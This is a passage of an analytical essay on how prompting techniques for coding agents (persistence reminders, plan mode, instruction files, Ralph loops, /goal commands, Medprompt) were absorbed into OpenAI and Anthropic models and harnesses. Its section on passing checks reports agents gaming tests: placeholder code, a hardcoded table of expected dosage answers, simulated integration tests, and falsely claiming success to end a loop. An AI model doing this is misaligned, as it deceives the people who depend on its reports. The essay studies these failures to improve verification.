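OpenAI doesn't make clear whether these are percentage points or relative gains. GPT-4.1's best score was 55%. If the reminders had raised it to that level, it would have started at about 35% (percentage points) or 46% (relative gain). These starting scores are only illustrations, because the prompt that produced the best score was much longer and included an eight-step strategy for fixing bugs.

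The combined gain is probably too large to be chance on either reading, but the gain from planning could be chance. With 500 problems and a success rate of 55%, the margin of error for the difference between two single runs is about six points, by the formula used for Claude Code's tests. OpenAI may have repeated its runs, which would make a gain of 4% more convincing.

OpenAI describes the reminders as turning GPT-4.1 from a "chatbot-like state" into a much more eager agent. A model that has mostly learned to answer people's messages would tend to report back before finishing the task. The planning reminder, a version of "think step by step" for agents, addresses a separate weakness. GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, so without the reminder it can make one tool call after another without writing any reasoning.

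OpenAI attributes its tips to "extensive internal testing". Programmers who built agents may well have written similar lines earlier, but OpenAI doesn't credit any of them here. As with quoting from long documents, the earliest version with a firm date is the developer's own advice.

### What Cursor changed for GPT-5

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, according to 9to5Mac. By default it searched thoroughly before acting, so OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* offers prompts to make it more or less eager. Programmers who want more eagerness can reuse GPT-4.1's persistence reminder almost unchanged, along with a new rule never to stop because of uncertainty. They can also reduce eagerness by lowering the reasoning effort or limiting tool calls. One example allows two calls and lets the model answer "even if it might not be fully correct".

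The same guide has a section on Cursor, a company whose code editor runs on models from several developers. Cursor tested GPT-5 before its release, and OpenAI describes what the company changed and why:

| What Cursor saw | What it changed |
|---|---|
| Long status updates and summaries interrupted users, while the code was terse and full of single-letter variable names | Set the API's verbosity control to low, then asked in the prompt for high verbosity in code only |
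| GPT-5 sometimes paused a long task to ask for clarification or the next step | Explained that users would see its edits as proposals they could reject, and told it almost never to ask before going ahead |
| On small tasks, GPT-5 searched repeatedly when it already knew enough | Renamed the prompt section "maximize_context_understanding" without "maximize_", and softened its demand for thoroughness |

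The instruction to be thorough helped older models, which had to be prompted to examine the context. GPT-5 did this without being told, and the old wording made it overuse its tools. GPT-4.1's tool-use reminder might have the same effect, since it also tells the model to look things up.

To stop the pauses, Cursor's prompt tells the model to continue and explains that the user can reject any edit. A wrong guess therefore does little harm. Cursor's text is unsuitable for an agent that writes directly to a live database, because the user can't reject its changes first.

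OpenAI names Cursor and quotes its prompts, which makes this a well-documented case of a customer's findings entering an official guide. It isn't a typical case, though, because Cursor had access to GPT-5 before the public did, so there was little of the usual delay between users discovering a technique and the developer recommending it. OpenAI gives no scores for the changes, only Cursor's observation that GPT-5 made better decisions about when to search.

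In the same guide, OpenAI credits unnamed early users with another technique. When building a web app from scratch, the model first writes a private marking scheme with five to seven categories, then revises its work until it would get top marks in all of them. OpenAI says users found that this improved the results, but again gives no figures.

A year later, OpenAI published *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026), in which four employees collect lessons, mostly about settings rather than wording, from startups they worked with. Hex, which makes data-analysis software, got its best results at low reasoning effort. Its research lead, Izzy Miller, said the model recognised when data was missing and didn't pursue bad leads. Such reports are useful, but OpenAI chose which customers to quote.

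### Early stopping in GPT-5.1

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* on 13 November 2025, three months after GPT-5 came out. The guide warns that GPT-5.1 could end long tasks before reaching a complete solution. The new model used far fewer tokens than GPT-5 on easy requests, and OpenAI notes that it was sometimes so concise that its answers were incomplete. This lower token use may also have caused some of the early stops.

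To fix this, OpenAI wrote a longer persistence text, which told the model to act as an "autonomous senior pair-programmer" and carry its changes through testing. Under this text, if the user asks "should we do x?" and the model's answer is yes, the model should also do x. That suits a programmer who wants a quick fix, but someone who asks "Should we delete the old accounts?" may only want an opinion.

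OpenAI also recommended GPT-4.1's planning reminder, almost word for word, for GPT-5.1's "none" mode, which switches off the model's reasoning to give faster responses. The same model can therefore need a written reminder to plan in one mode and have little use for it in another. OpenAI reused the persistence reminder in its prompt for Tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

OpenAI credits the guide's techniques partly to partners who build agents for customers. It doesn't say which partner suggested which technique, so this credit is weaker evidence of where the techniques came from than the section on Cursor.

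### Leaner prompts for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI's 2026 warning about outdated instructions also covers absolute commands, such as "MUST plan" and "do NOT guess" in GPT-4.1's reminders. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reserves words like "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules without exceptions, such as safety rules and required output fields. When the model has to judge whether to search, ask or continue, OpenAI recommends a decision rule. For example, after each search the model should check whether it can now answer the main request with useful evidence, and answer if it can. This rule encourages the model to stop once it has enough evidence, whereas the GPT-4.1 text mainly discouraged stopping.

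OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding-agent tests, while cutting total tokens by 41–66% and costs by 33–67%. If the gains are relative and the score is the share of tasks solved, the cost per solved task fell by between 39% (smallest gain and smallest saving, 1 − 0.67/1.10) and 71% (largest gain and largest saving, 1 − 0.33/1.15).

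The savings arise because the harness resends the system prompt at every step. A 10,000-token prompt uses 500,000 input tokens over 50 steps, and halving it saves 250,000, although the API charges less for text it has stored from an earlier step. The higher scores may have come partly from removing contradictions like those Anthropic found in Claude Code. OpenAI's GPT-5 guide gives the example of a clinic's prompt that forbade booking without the patient's consent, then told the model to assign urgent patients a slot without contacting them.

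OpenAI calls the figures "directional" and expects results to vary. It doesn't publish the prompts, the starting scores or the number of runs. The advice also combines removing repeated instructions, removing repeated examples and simplifying tool descriptions. The figures are decent evidence against bloated prompts, but they don't show that a single persistence reminder does any harm. Anthropic, which cut Claude Code's prompt by 80% the same month, reported only that scores hadn't measurably fallen.

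OpenAI recommends a more cautious method than its headline figures suggest. It advises programmers to start with a prompt that works, remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and repeat the same tests after each deletion. It also advises them to keep any example that corrects a measured fault.

By this point OpenAI was describing its model as "proactive and persistent", and its advice was mostly about limits. If the user asks GPT-5.6 to explain, review or plan something, the prompt should tell it to report back without changing anything. This reverses the GPT-5.1 rule about "should we do x?". If the user asks for a fix, the model can edit local files and run safe tests without asking. It should ask before buying or destroying anything, writing to outside systems or greatly expanding the task. OpenAI also warns that repeating phrases such as "ask first" makes the model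 request approval for safe, expected actions.

Older models still need the older advice. Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026), a record of changes to OpenAI's documentation, lists separate guides for eight models from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6, all added on 9 July 2026. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* still contains the three reminders and an instruction to add rules about persistence and tool use where needed. A programmer who follows the newest guide while using an older model could delete lines that the model depends on.

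### GPT-6 Astra stops to ask

On 3 September 2026, eight weeks after those changes, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes Astra as better than earlier models at staying coherent during long tasks, but more likely to ask a question where they would have made an assumption. As a result, it can stop when the user expects it to continue.

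OpenAI again supplies text to correct this. One passage tells Astra to favour action and continue until it reaches the user's goal. Another tells it to treat phrases such as "can you" and "help me" as instructions to do the work, rather than just answering "Yes" and waiting. OpenAI also suggests having Astra finish everything it is already allowed to do before asking for approval. If the task is to update a website, for example, Astra should prepare the whole update and ask only before publishing it.

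The questions are partly deliberate. OpenAI says Astra asks them because it was designed to be a better collaborator, which includes asking when the answer could materially change the result. OpenAI also reports in Astra's system card that changes to the training data and to how the model's attempts were graded made it better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. A model that is more careful about what it is allowed to do has more reasons to check, so the same training may well have caused some of the unwanted pauses. I haven't seen OpenAI make that connection.

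How much a question delays the work depends on the harness. According to OpenAI's launch post, Astra can ask a question in Codex and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but holds off on consequential decisions. In a simpler harness that ends the turn at every question, asking one can hold up the whole task.

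Some pauses come from instructions the programmer has forgotten about. OpenAI warns that Astra is more sensitive than its predecessors to text in skills and project files, and that an unclear or conflicting line there can make it stop early. It suggests asking the model to name the file and quote the line responsible. Trying this before adding another persistence reminder makes sense, because the cause may be an old "ask first" instruction elsewhere.

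OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, according to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). OpenAI reports in *Using GPT-6.2* that Astra may still propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. It suggests a prompt telling the model that if it is about to finish with a plan, a suggestion or a routine question, it should take that step itself, provided it has authorisation. OpenAI adds that higher reasoning effort can help the model persist through its final checks.

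The reminders that returned are worded more carefully than the old ones. The table lists the reasons for stopping given in each model's main persistence text.

| Model | Date | When the text lets the model stop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | When it is sure the problem is solved |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | When it is sure the problem is solved, but never because of uncertainty |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | When the task is fully handled, or the user pauses or redirects it |
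| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | When the goal is complete, or the next action is clearly destructive or irreversible |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | When the scope changes significantly, something blocks the work, the user must make a decision, or the next action is destructive or irreversible |

A programmer who solves Astra's pauses by pasting in a prompt saved from 2025 would get the persistence without most of these limits.

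### Why persistence came back

OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 guides contain no general reminder to plan before each tool call. Astra doesn't allow the "none" setting, which switches reasoning off, in either version, so it can always plan before it acts. Training and the removal of that setting have probably made the reminder unnecessary on the main models. It might still help GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model that allows "none".

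Persistence is harder to settle by training because the right amount depends on the task. Let p be the probability that the model has guessed the user's wishes correctly, W the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and I the cost of interrupting the user. Asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × W > I

Suppose the model is 90% sure and an interruption takes five minutes of the user's time. If a wrong edit takes ten minutes to undo, guessing loses one minute on average, so the model should go ahead. If a wrong command deletes records that would take 16 hours to rebuild, guessing loses 96 minutes on average, so the model should ask. With its text about rejecting edits, Cursor in effect told GPT-5 that a wrong edit would take little time to undo.

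A model trained to ask less will suit the first user but put the second at risk. Each new model balances the two users' needs differently, and programmers have to adjust that balance for their products. A programmer who rightly deleted the persistence reminder for GPT-5.6, because training had made it unnecessary, may therefore have to restore it for Astra. OpenAI's migration skill, which mostly shortened prompts for GPT-5.5, can now also apply the GPT-6 advice on unnecessary pauses.

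The size of the reversal is unknown, because these guides don't give rates of early stopping. OpenAI's only score for the persistence text is for GPT-4.1, and that score also reflects the other two reminders. A useful test would give GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra the same long tasks, with and without the new text, and count both early stops and actions the user hadn't authorised. Counting only finished tasks could favour a prompt that led the model to take more unauthorised actions.

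## Coding workflows that became built-in commands: plan mode, instruction files and repeat loops

A reminder to persist works only if the model follows it, but a harness can run the model again whenever the model stops. Programmers were doing this with a one-line script more than nine months before OpenAI added a similar command to Codex in April 2026.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says such features generally arise from what he calls latent demand, where people are already trying to do something, often awkwardly, and the developer makes it easier. He says every part of Claude Code after the first version came about this way. He made these comments in an interview from about February 2026, which Versolexis published as a machine transcript.

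His colleague Cat Wu gave a different account in Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a 2025 interview with both of them. She said that most planned features were things the people building them wished the product had. Both accounts can be true, since Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code themselves. But an engineer who builds a feature for her own work isn't adopting anything from outside users, so it matters whether Cherny means demand from those users or from Anthropic's engineers.

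### Plan mode

Programmers often told Claude to work out an approach before writing any code. This is sensible because correcting a plan is much quicker than undoing changes to twenty files. Cherny says he was reading GitHub issues and Anthropic's internal feedback channel one Sunday night, wrote plan mode in about 30 minutes, and released it before Monday morning. Outside users can post GitHub issues, so at least some of the demand probably came from them.

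Anthropic's (2026) changelog lists improvements to plan mode on 24 June 2025, so the feature existed within four months of Claude Code's first release.

According to Cherny, plan mode only adds a sentence to the prompt, something like "Please don't code." Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, looked at what the program sends and found rather more:

- Repeated reminders that Claude must not edit anything except the plan, or run any command that changes the system.
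- A procedure in four phases, in which Claude studies the request and the code, designs an approach, checks it against the request, and writes the final plan.
- A text file for the plan, which Claude edits with its ordinary editing tool.
- Tools for entering and leaving plan mode. When Claude leaves, the user sees the plan and can approve it.

Cherny may have been remembering his first version, though he spoke in the present tense about two months after Ronacher's post. He was right that plan mode works through a prompt. Ronacher had expected Claude Code to remove the tools for changing files, but they were still available, and only the prompt discouraged Claude from using them. A programmer could get most of the same behaviour, apart from the approval screen, by pasting in a similar prompt. Anyone who uses plan mode to protect files is therefore mostly relying on Claude to follow instructions.

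The harness can also do things that a typed request can't. Since August 2025, users have been able to set it to use Opus, the larger model, for planning and Sonnet for everything else.

Neither Ronacher nor Cherny measured whether planning first leads to better code. In limited trials, Ronacher saw little difference in how Claude used its tools. He prefers to keep the plan in his own file, where he can edit it. Cherny starts about 80% of his sessions in plan mode. He used to have to watch the models carry out a plan, but says recent ones almost always carry out a good plan correctly, which is an improvement in the models rather than in plan mode.

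By December 2025 Claude could enter plan mode without the user asking, so the technique was now partly a default. Cherny thought that within a month people might not need to ask for it at all. In November 2026, Anthropic's changelog still mentioned the tool for leaving plan mode. A more capable model may need less help with planning, but many users will still want to approve a large change before it happens.

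### From private notes to CLAUDE.md

Claude Code starts each session with an empty context, so programmers had to explain their projects again each time. People got round this by keeping notes in markdown, a simple text format, and telling Claude to read them. According to Cherny, this habit led to CLAUDE.md, a file that Claude Code loads automatically at the start of every session.

He dates the habit to late 2024, before Anthropic released Claude Code, so the people writing the notes were his colleagues. CLAUDE.md is therefore a weak example of a developer adopting a technique from outside users, though it is a good example of latent demand. He had given another origin in the Latent Space interview, where he said his team considered elaborate memory systems, drawing on research and other companies' products, and settled on the simplest thing that could work. Both accounts can be true if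 the team saw the need from their colleagues' habit and chose the form for its simplicity. The interviewer compared CLAUDE.md to Cursor's rules files, so at least one other product also used the idea.

Claude Code reads the CLAUDE.md instruction files in the current folder and every folder above it, and joins them with the current folder's file last. Later files don't override earlier ones, and if two conflict, Claude may follow either. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per file because Claude follows longer files less reliably. It describes the files as context rather than enforced rules. To ensure Claude never does something, a programmer needs a hook, a script that Claude Code runs at a fixed point and that can block the action.

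Suppose the hospital's programmers use Claude Code to maintain their dosage calculator. Their CLAUDE.md might contain two lines, "Plan before you edit" and "This database stores doses in micrograms." A later model may well plan without being told, so the programmers could delete the first line. They would still need the second, because a model can't learn from general training how a private database stores doses.

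Cherny's personal instruction file has two lines, both about how his team approves code. He recommends that people with very long files delete them, start again, and add a line only when the model goes wrong. He expects each new model to need fewer lines. He estimates that the software and instructions around a model improve results by perhaps 10–20%, and that the next model then wipes out the gain. He gave no data for this estimate, and it can't apply to facts like the one about micrograms.

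Claude Code also has automatic memory, which MemoryPlugin's *Claude Code Memory, Explained* dates to early 2026. Claude writes notes for itself from the user's corrections and from what it learns while working. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes into every session, so users no longer have to write notes themselves or tell the model to read them. But a mistaken note can mislead Claude in every later session, and the user may not know the note exists.

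OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* recommends keeping an agent's memory in files that people can open, edit and compare over time, which makes such mistakes easier to find. Anthropic's "/doctor" command now checks for instructions that conflict or were written for older models. It proposes edits and makes them only if the user agrees.

Claude Code's later support for AGENTS.md is a better example of outside demand. Many projects keep their instructions in this file, which other coding agents read but Claude Code originally did not. Users either made a CLAUDE.md that imported it or wrote a line telling Claude to read it. Sometime between August and early November 2026, Claude Code began to read AGENTS.md directly in projects with no CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's documentation now explains what to do with these workarounds.

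### How the Ralph loop works

The programmer Geoffrey Huntley published his loop on 14 July 2025, according to Future AGI, and named it after Ralph Wiggum, a dim but persistent boy in *The Simpsons*. Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, gives the whole script as one line:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

It sends the same file of instructions to a coding agent, waits for the agent to finish, and starts again. With Huntley's instructions, each round goes roughly like this:

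1. The script starts a new copy of the agent with an empty context and gives it the prompt.
2. The agent reads the specifications and a to-do list, `fix_plan.md`, and chooses the most important item.
3. It searches the existing code to check that nobody has already done the work, then does it.
4. It runs the tests for the part it changed.
5. If they pass, it updates the to-do list and saves the changes in git.
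6. The agent exits, and the script returns to step 1.

Write p for the prompt, Dₜ for the files on disk at the start of round t, and yₜ for everything that the agent writes during that round. In one long session, the probability of the next stretch of work is

P(yₜ | p, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, Dₜ; θ)

while in Huntley's loop it is

P(yₜ | p, Dₜ; θ)

Earlier rounds can affect later ones only through the files, so the agent can't build on muddled reasoning from three hours ago unless it wrote that reasoning to a file.

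Huntley starts each round with a fresh context because, he says, results get worse as the context fills up, which agrees with the tests that Hong and colleagues ran on long inputs. He assumes about 170,000 usable tokens. Suppose the specifications take up 20,000 tokens and each task adds 10,000. A single session would be full after 15 tasks, whereas each round of the loop would need only 30,000 tokens. But the agent would have to load the specifications 15 times, which Huntley admits is wasteful.

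The model also doesn't retain its reasons for earlier work between rounds, so Huntley has it explain in the code why each test matters. This helps prevent a later round from deleting the test as pointless. The model records the commands for building the program in another file, `AGENT.md`.

Tests, compilers and other automatic checks reject bad code within a round, but the script has no check for the project as a whole and runs until somebody stops it. Huntley watched the to-do list closely and often had the agent replace it with a new one. His rule is one item per round, though he allows more when things are going well, but in his published prompt he asks for the ten most important items.

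### From a script to a plugin and two goal commands

Anthropic released a plugin based on the loop in December 2025, five months after Huntley's post. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* says the plugin implements "the Ralph Wiggum technique", so this is one of the clearest cases of a developer adopting an outside user's technique. The page lists 196,527 installations.

The plugin uses a stop hook, which runs when Claude tries to end its turn. The hook keeps sending the same prompt until Claude writes an agreed phrase, such as "DONE", or reaches a maximum number of rounds. As in the original loop, Claude can see its earlier changes to the files, but it stays in the same session, so its context keeps filling up.

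In *A Brief History of Ralph*, Dex (2026) considers this a basic misunderstanding. The point, he says, was to divide the work into small pieces with independent contexts, not to run forever. The plugin also broke in ways he found confusing, and he went back to his own script. Dex's company makes a coding tool too, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his description of the difference is accurate. Cherny himself, talking about teams of agents, praised "uncorrelated context windows", meaning contexts that the agent's own earlier work hasn't polluted.

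OpenAI added a command called /goal to Codex on 30 April 2026. Willison (2026) described it in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* as OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* doesn't mention Ralph, but it recommends the command to anyone who would otherwise keep typing "Keep going" or "Run the benchmark again", so OpenAI knew that users were running the loop by hand.

OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that Codex uses the text of a goal as both the first prompt and the test of completion. When a turn ends, Codex adds a hidden prompt that tells the model to compare the goal with evidence such as test results. The model then marks the goal complete if it finds that the goal has been met, and continues working if not. If the model takes a turn without using any tool, Codex doesn't start another automatically. A token budget can also end the run, though Vaughan's *Goal Mode*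 (2026) notes that reaching the budget prompts the model to wrap up rather than cutting it off. From version 0.133.0, the goal command was available without a special setting, but the user still has to set a goal.

Claude Code got its own /goal about two weeks after Codex, according to Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026). It works through a stop hook, like the plugin, but a smaller model decides whether the work is finished, instead of Claude itself. After each turn, the smaller model reads the goal and the conversation and returns one of three verdicts: not yet met, met or impossible. If the goal is not yet met, Claude gets the reason as guidance for its next turn.

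| Version | Context | Who decides that the work is finished | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huntley's script, July 2025 | New each round | The person watching | None |
| Anthropic's plugin, December 2025 | Same session | Claude, by writing an agreed phrase | Number of rounds |
| Codex goal, April 2026 | Same conversation | The working model, after checking the evidence | Token budget |
| Claude Code goal, May 2026 | Same session | A smaller model that reads the conversation | Turns or time, if the user includes them in the goal |

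Both goal commands have better ways to stop than the script, but unlike the script, neither starts each iteration with a fresh context. OpenAI argues that the model needs the files, commands and reasoning already in the conversation. Keeping them is an advantage when a failed attempt shows what to try next.

Long runs depend on compaction. Vaughan's *Codex CLI /goal* (2026) describes a reported bug in which Codex stopped adding its hidden prompt after compaction, so the model continued without its guardrails. The suggested workaround was to split a large goal into several small ones. In *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*, a user similarly reports that a fresh, narrow task went better than a heavily compacted one. Working in smaller tasks is close to Huntley's rule of one item per round, except that the user has to divide the work.

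By August 2026, users no longer had to write the goal themselves. Claude could propose a completion condition for them to accept or decline (Tech Dev Notes, *Claude Code 2.1.227*, 2026).

### Whether looping improves the result

The best-known product of the loop is CURSED, a programming language that Huntley had an agent invent and build. Dex reports that it launched in September 2025 with a standard library and a compiler written in CURSED itself, after the agent had built versions in three other languages. CURSED shows that the loop can produce something large and unusual, but it is unclear how much the loop itself contributed, because Huntley spent months watching the agent and changing its prompt. It took him a month to notice that his specification defined one keyword in two contradictory ways.

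Huntley sometimes woke up to code that didn't compile and had to choose between discarding the night's work and writing new prompts to fix it. He recommends the loop only for new projects and expects it to get them about 90% done.

Dex used one loop to write specifications for a productivity app and another to build it. He didn't read the specifications, which were bad, so the app was bad too. He also spent an hour with Claude and a colleague writing standards for some untidy code, then left a loop running for six hours to apply them. His team mostly liked the result but never used it, because other people had changed the same files in the meantime. He now runs a loop once a night and merges one small change each morning. A loop that runs too long may also add things nobody wanted, such as post-quantum cryptography.

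OpenAI's example for /goal is more precise about what the agent achieved. Codex had to reproduce a finance paper on training neural networks to hedge risk. It rebuilt the pricing model and matched a reference price, but could only approximate the trained results because the original random seeds and training data weren't available. Its report distinguished the matched price from the approximate results. But this is one case, chosen by OpenAI, and there was no comparison run using an ordinary prompt.

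These accounts make it plausible that looping helps with long, well-specified work, but they don't show how much. A fair test would give the same model the same specification and token budget in three arrangements: a script with fresh contexts, a goal command, and one long session in which a person types "continue". Experimenters would then score the programs with tests withheld from the agent.

### Passing the check without doing the work

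The unseen tests matter because a loop accepts whatever passes the check. Huntley found that Claude tended to write placeholders, code that compiles but does little or nothing. He guessed that it did this because training had rewarded it for code that compiles. He added a line in capitals to his prompt demanding full implementations "OR I WILL YELL AT YOU", but he warns that the agent may ignore even that. To fix the problem, he ran more rounds that searched for placeholders and added them to the to-do list.

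Repetition makes this worse. Suppose that in each round the agent has a probability g of passing the check by doing the work and a probability f of passing it some other way. If the loop stops at the first pass, and the probabilities stay the same from round to round, the share of finished runs that are genuine is

g / (g + f)

On an easy task, where each round has a 20% chance of a genuine pass (g = 0.20) and a 5% chance of a false one (f = 0.05), 80% of passes are genuine. On a hard task with g = 0.01 and the same f, only 17% are. Running more rounds makes a pass more likely but doesn't change these shares. Within 20 rounds, 71% of the hard runs would pass (1 − 0.94²⁰), and the user would see the same success message whether the pass was genuine or false.

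The separate judge in Claude Code's /goal solves only part of this problem. It can't run commands or open files, so it can judge only from what appears in the conversation. Osmani (2026), in *Practical Loop Engineering*, warns that it doesn't assess quality and only checks whether the conversation shows that Claude met the stated conditions. In his example, an agent accepts a page's speed after testing it on a desktop computer, when the user cares about phones. The forum report about Codex describes "integration" tests that used only simulated components, although such tests are supposed to check that real components work together.

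Users can tighten the goal to rule out shortcuts. The security firm Trail of Bits uses /goal to look for vulnerabilities in software. *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes one goal, which is to find exactly one unreported critical flaw that a remote attacker could exploit in the normal configuration. Whenever the firm finds the model taking a shortcut, it rules that shortcut out in the next version of the prompt. Huntley tuned his prompts in the same way. The method is practical, but it rules out only shortcuts that somebody has noticed.

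It also helps to let the model report that it can't finish a task. With the plugin, Claude can end the loop early only by claiming success, which gives it a reason to overstate what it has done. Claude Code's "impossible" verdict and OpenAI's advice to specify when Codex should stop and report that it is blocked both reduce that incentive.

For stronger checks, Anthropic suggests a script that blocks Claude from finishing until the tests pass, or a second agent that tries to refute the result. The script can block Claude only eight times in a row, and it doesn't help if the tests are poor. If the hospital's programmers set the goal "all twelve dosage tests pass", the agent could write a table of the twelve expected answers. The tests would pass, and the script would let the agent finish. A second agent that read the code would probably notice the table, and a test of a thirteenth dose that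 the first agent had never seen would probably expose it too.

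## Whether absorption closes the elicitation gap for later models

Plan mode, goal commands and trained reasoning all raise the score a model gets under ordinary use. But the elicitation gap can remain, because it also depends on the best score anyone can get from the same model. An old technique may still help a new model if the developer hasn't fully absorbed it. The new model may also have abilities that no known technique draws out, and absorbing old techniques doesn't close that part of the gap.

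For a new model, write S(0) for the score under ordinary use, S(t) for the score with technique t, S(k) for the score with the best technique known so far, and S* for the score with the best technique that could exist. Then

remaining benefit of t = S(t) − S(0)

untapped ability = S* − S(k)

When a developer trains t into the model, the remaining benefit of t should fall towards zero. The untapped ability doesn't depend on S(0), so a better default doesn't change it. A new round of training can increase or reduce it, and nobody can measure S* directly. In the pharmacist's case, training the units sentence into the new model didn't reveal the method that later raised the model's best score from 83 to 90.

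### Medprompt and o1-preview

Medprompt, which a Microsoft group published in 2023, was one of the most elaborate prompting methods of its time. It answers a multiple-choice medical question in four steps:

1. Search a collection of solved questions for the ones most similar to the new question, and put them in the prompt.
2. Attach an explanation to each, written by GPT-4 itself, and drop any question where GPT-4's explanation led to the wrong answer.
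3. Have the model reason before it answers.
4. Ask several times with the answer choices in a different order, and take the majority answer.

The filter in step 2 is the one STaR used to collect training material, except that here the surviving solutions go into the prompt.

OpenAI released o1-preview less than a year after Medprompt was published. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) compared the model with Medprompt, their own method, in *From Medprompt to o1*. All of them worked at Microsoft except one, who worked at OpenAI.

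| Test | GPT-4, bare question | GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt | o1-preview, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing questions) | 78.9% | 90.2% | 96.0% |
| MedMCQA | 69.5% | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| Japanese licensing exam, 2024 | not tested | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | 86.0% | 95.8% | 93.6% |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 93.0% | 95.2% | 97.0% |

With no special prompting, o1-preview beat Medprompt on nearly every test, though Medprompt stayed ahead on clinical knowledge. The Japanese exam matters most because it took place after o1-preview's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the answers. On that exam, o1-preview led by 5.5 points, or about 15 of the 275 usable questions.

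Differences other than trained reasoning also seem to have affected how GPT-4 Turbo and o1-preview scored, so the results don't establish that OpenAI trained Medprompt's benefits into o1-preview. GPT-4o, which has no built-in reasoning, scored 92.7% on the Japanese exam from the bare question, the same score GPT-4 Turbo reached only with Medprompt. On professional medicine, GPT-4o scored 97.4%, slightly above o1-preview. Some of the gain that Medprompt used to provide therefore came from an ordinary model upgrade.

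The table also doesn't measure the elicitation gap for o1-preview, meaning how much better it could do with help. It compares the new model's default performance with the old model's best, which shows only how far models have progressed.

Nori and colleagues tested that too, by applying Medprompt's parts to o1-preview one at a time. Five worked examples made it significantly worse on MedQA, and across all the tests, examples on average either made no difference or lowered performance. A fuller description of the task helped a little, and taking a majority vote helped on every test.

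Voting probably still helped o1-preview because it corrects random mistakes, which a model can make even when it reasons well. Asking for steps added little because o1-preview already reasoned step by step. If a model gets a question right on 70% of attempts, at least three out of five attempts will be right 84% of the time. If it gets the question right on only 30% of attempts, that figure falls to 16%, so voting makes the result worse. A developer could run the vote by default, but every question would then cost about five times as much.

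Wording still had some effect on how much o1-preview reasoned. The model reasoned more and generally scored better when told to take as long as it liked than when told that the user was in an emergency and needed an answer immediately. The effort setting that OpenAI later gave o1 also adjusts how much the model reasons.

Medprompt also kept some value on cheaper models. On the 1,273 MedQA questions, GPT-4o scored about 88% with ordinary examples, at a cost of about $5, and about 92% with Medprompt, at about $50. With a vote over five attempts, o1-preview scored about 96% and cost about $500. Each extra correct answer cost about 90 cents when moving from ordinary examples to Medprompt, and about $9 when moving from Medprompt to o1-preview. The researchers note that some MedQA questions are faulty, so 96% may already be close to the highest possible score.

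### Rules that stopped helping

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) reports a "prompting inversion", in which instructions that help one model hinder its successor. Khan, an independent researcher, tested three prompts on the GSM8K school maths problems. The first was the question alone, and the second added "Let's think step-by-step". The third, which he calls Sculpting, told the model that it was "a pure mathematical reasoning engine", required it to show its steps, and forbade it to use common sense or outside knowledge.

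| Prompt | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 88% | 94.00% |
| Step by step | 93% | 96.36% |
| Rules and steps | 97% | 94.00% |

The rules were "detrimental" on GPT-5, as the abstract says, only in comparison with the step-by-step prompt. GPT-5 gave 1,238 correct answers both with the rules and with the bare question. Since the rules also required step-by-step reasoning, they seem to have cancelled any benefit from it.

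Khan's examples show how this could happen. One problem says that Ben's phone is "two times older" than a one-year-old phone. Most people take this to mean Ben's phone is two years old. Under the rules, GPT-5 read it as one year plus two more and got three. In another problem, GPT-5 wouldn't take a further 10% off "the sale price" because the problem hadn't stated that price as a number, even though GPT-5 had just calculated it.

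The evidence that the rules helped GPT-4o is much weaker. They beat the step-by-step prompt by four points, but with 100 problems and one run each, the margin of error on that difference is about six points. Some of Khan's examples don't support the claim either. In one, the model had to continue the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o identified the differences as 1, 2, 3 and 4 and answered 17. Khan expects 18 and marks this answer wrong, but 17 fits the printed sequence. In two other examples, both prompts led to the right answer.

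It is also unclear which model Khan tested as GPT-5, because he lists it as "gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01", a date ten months before GPT-5 came out. If the results are sound, they contradict the paper's title, because the best score on the newest model came from a version of the 2022 phrase. That score was 2.4 points higher than the score for the bare question, with a margin of error of about 1.7, so chance doesn't easily explain the gain. However, part of it could come from the marking. Khan's program looked for a labelled or boxed answer and otherwise took the last number in the response, so it would count a correct "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" as 40 if the response contained nothing else.

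A chart-reading test from the same month suggests the same conclusion as Nori and colleagues' comparison. *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025) credits the newer model, rather than better prompts, with fixing the older one's mistakes. It also cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which describes how a router in ChatGPT chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, partly based on phrases such as "think hard about this". The old request to think hard can therefore still change the answer, but partly by changing which model gives it.

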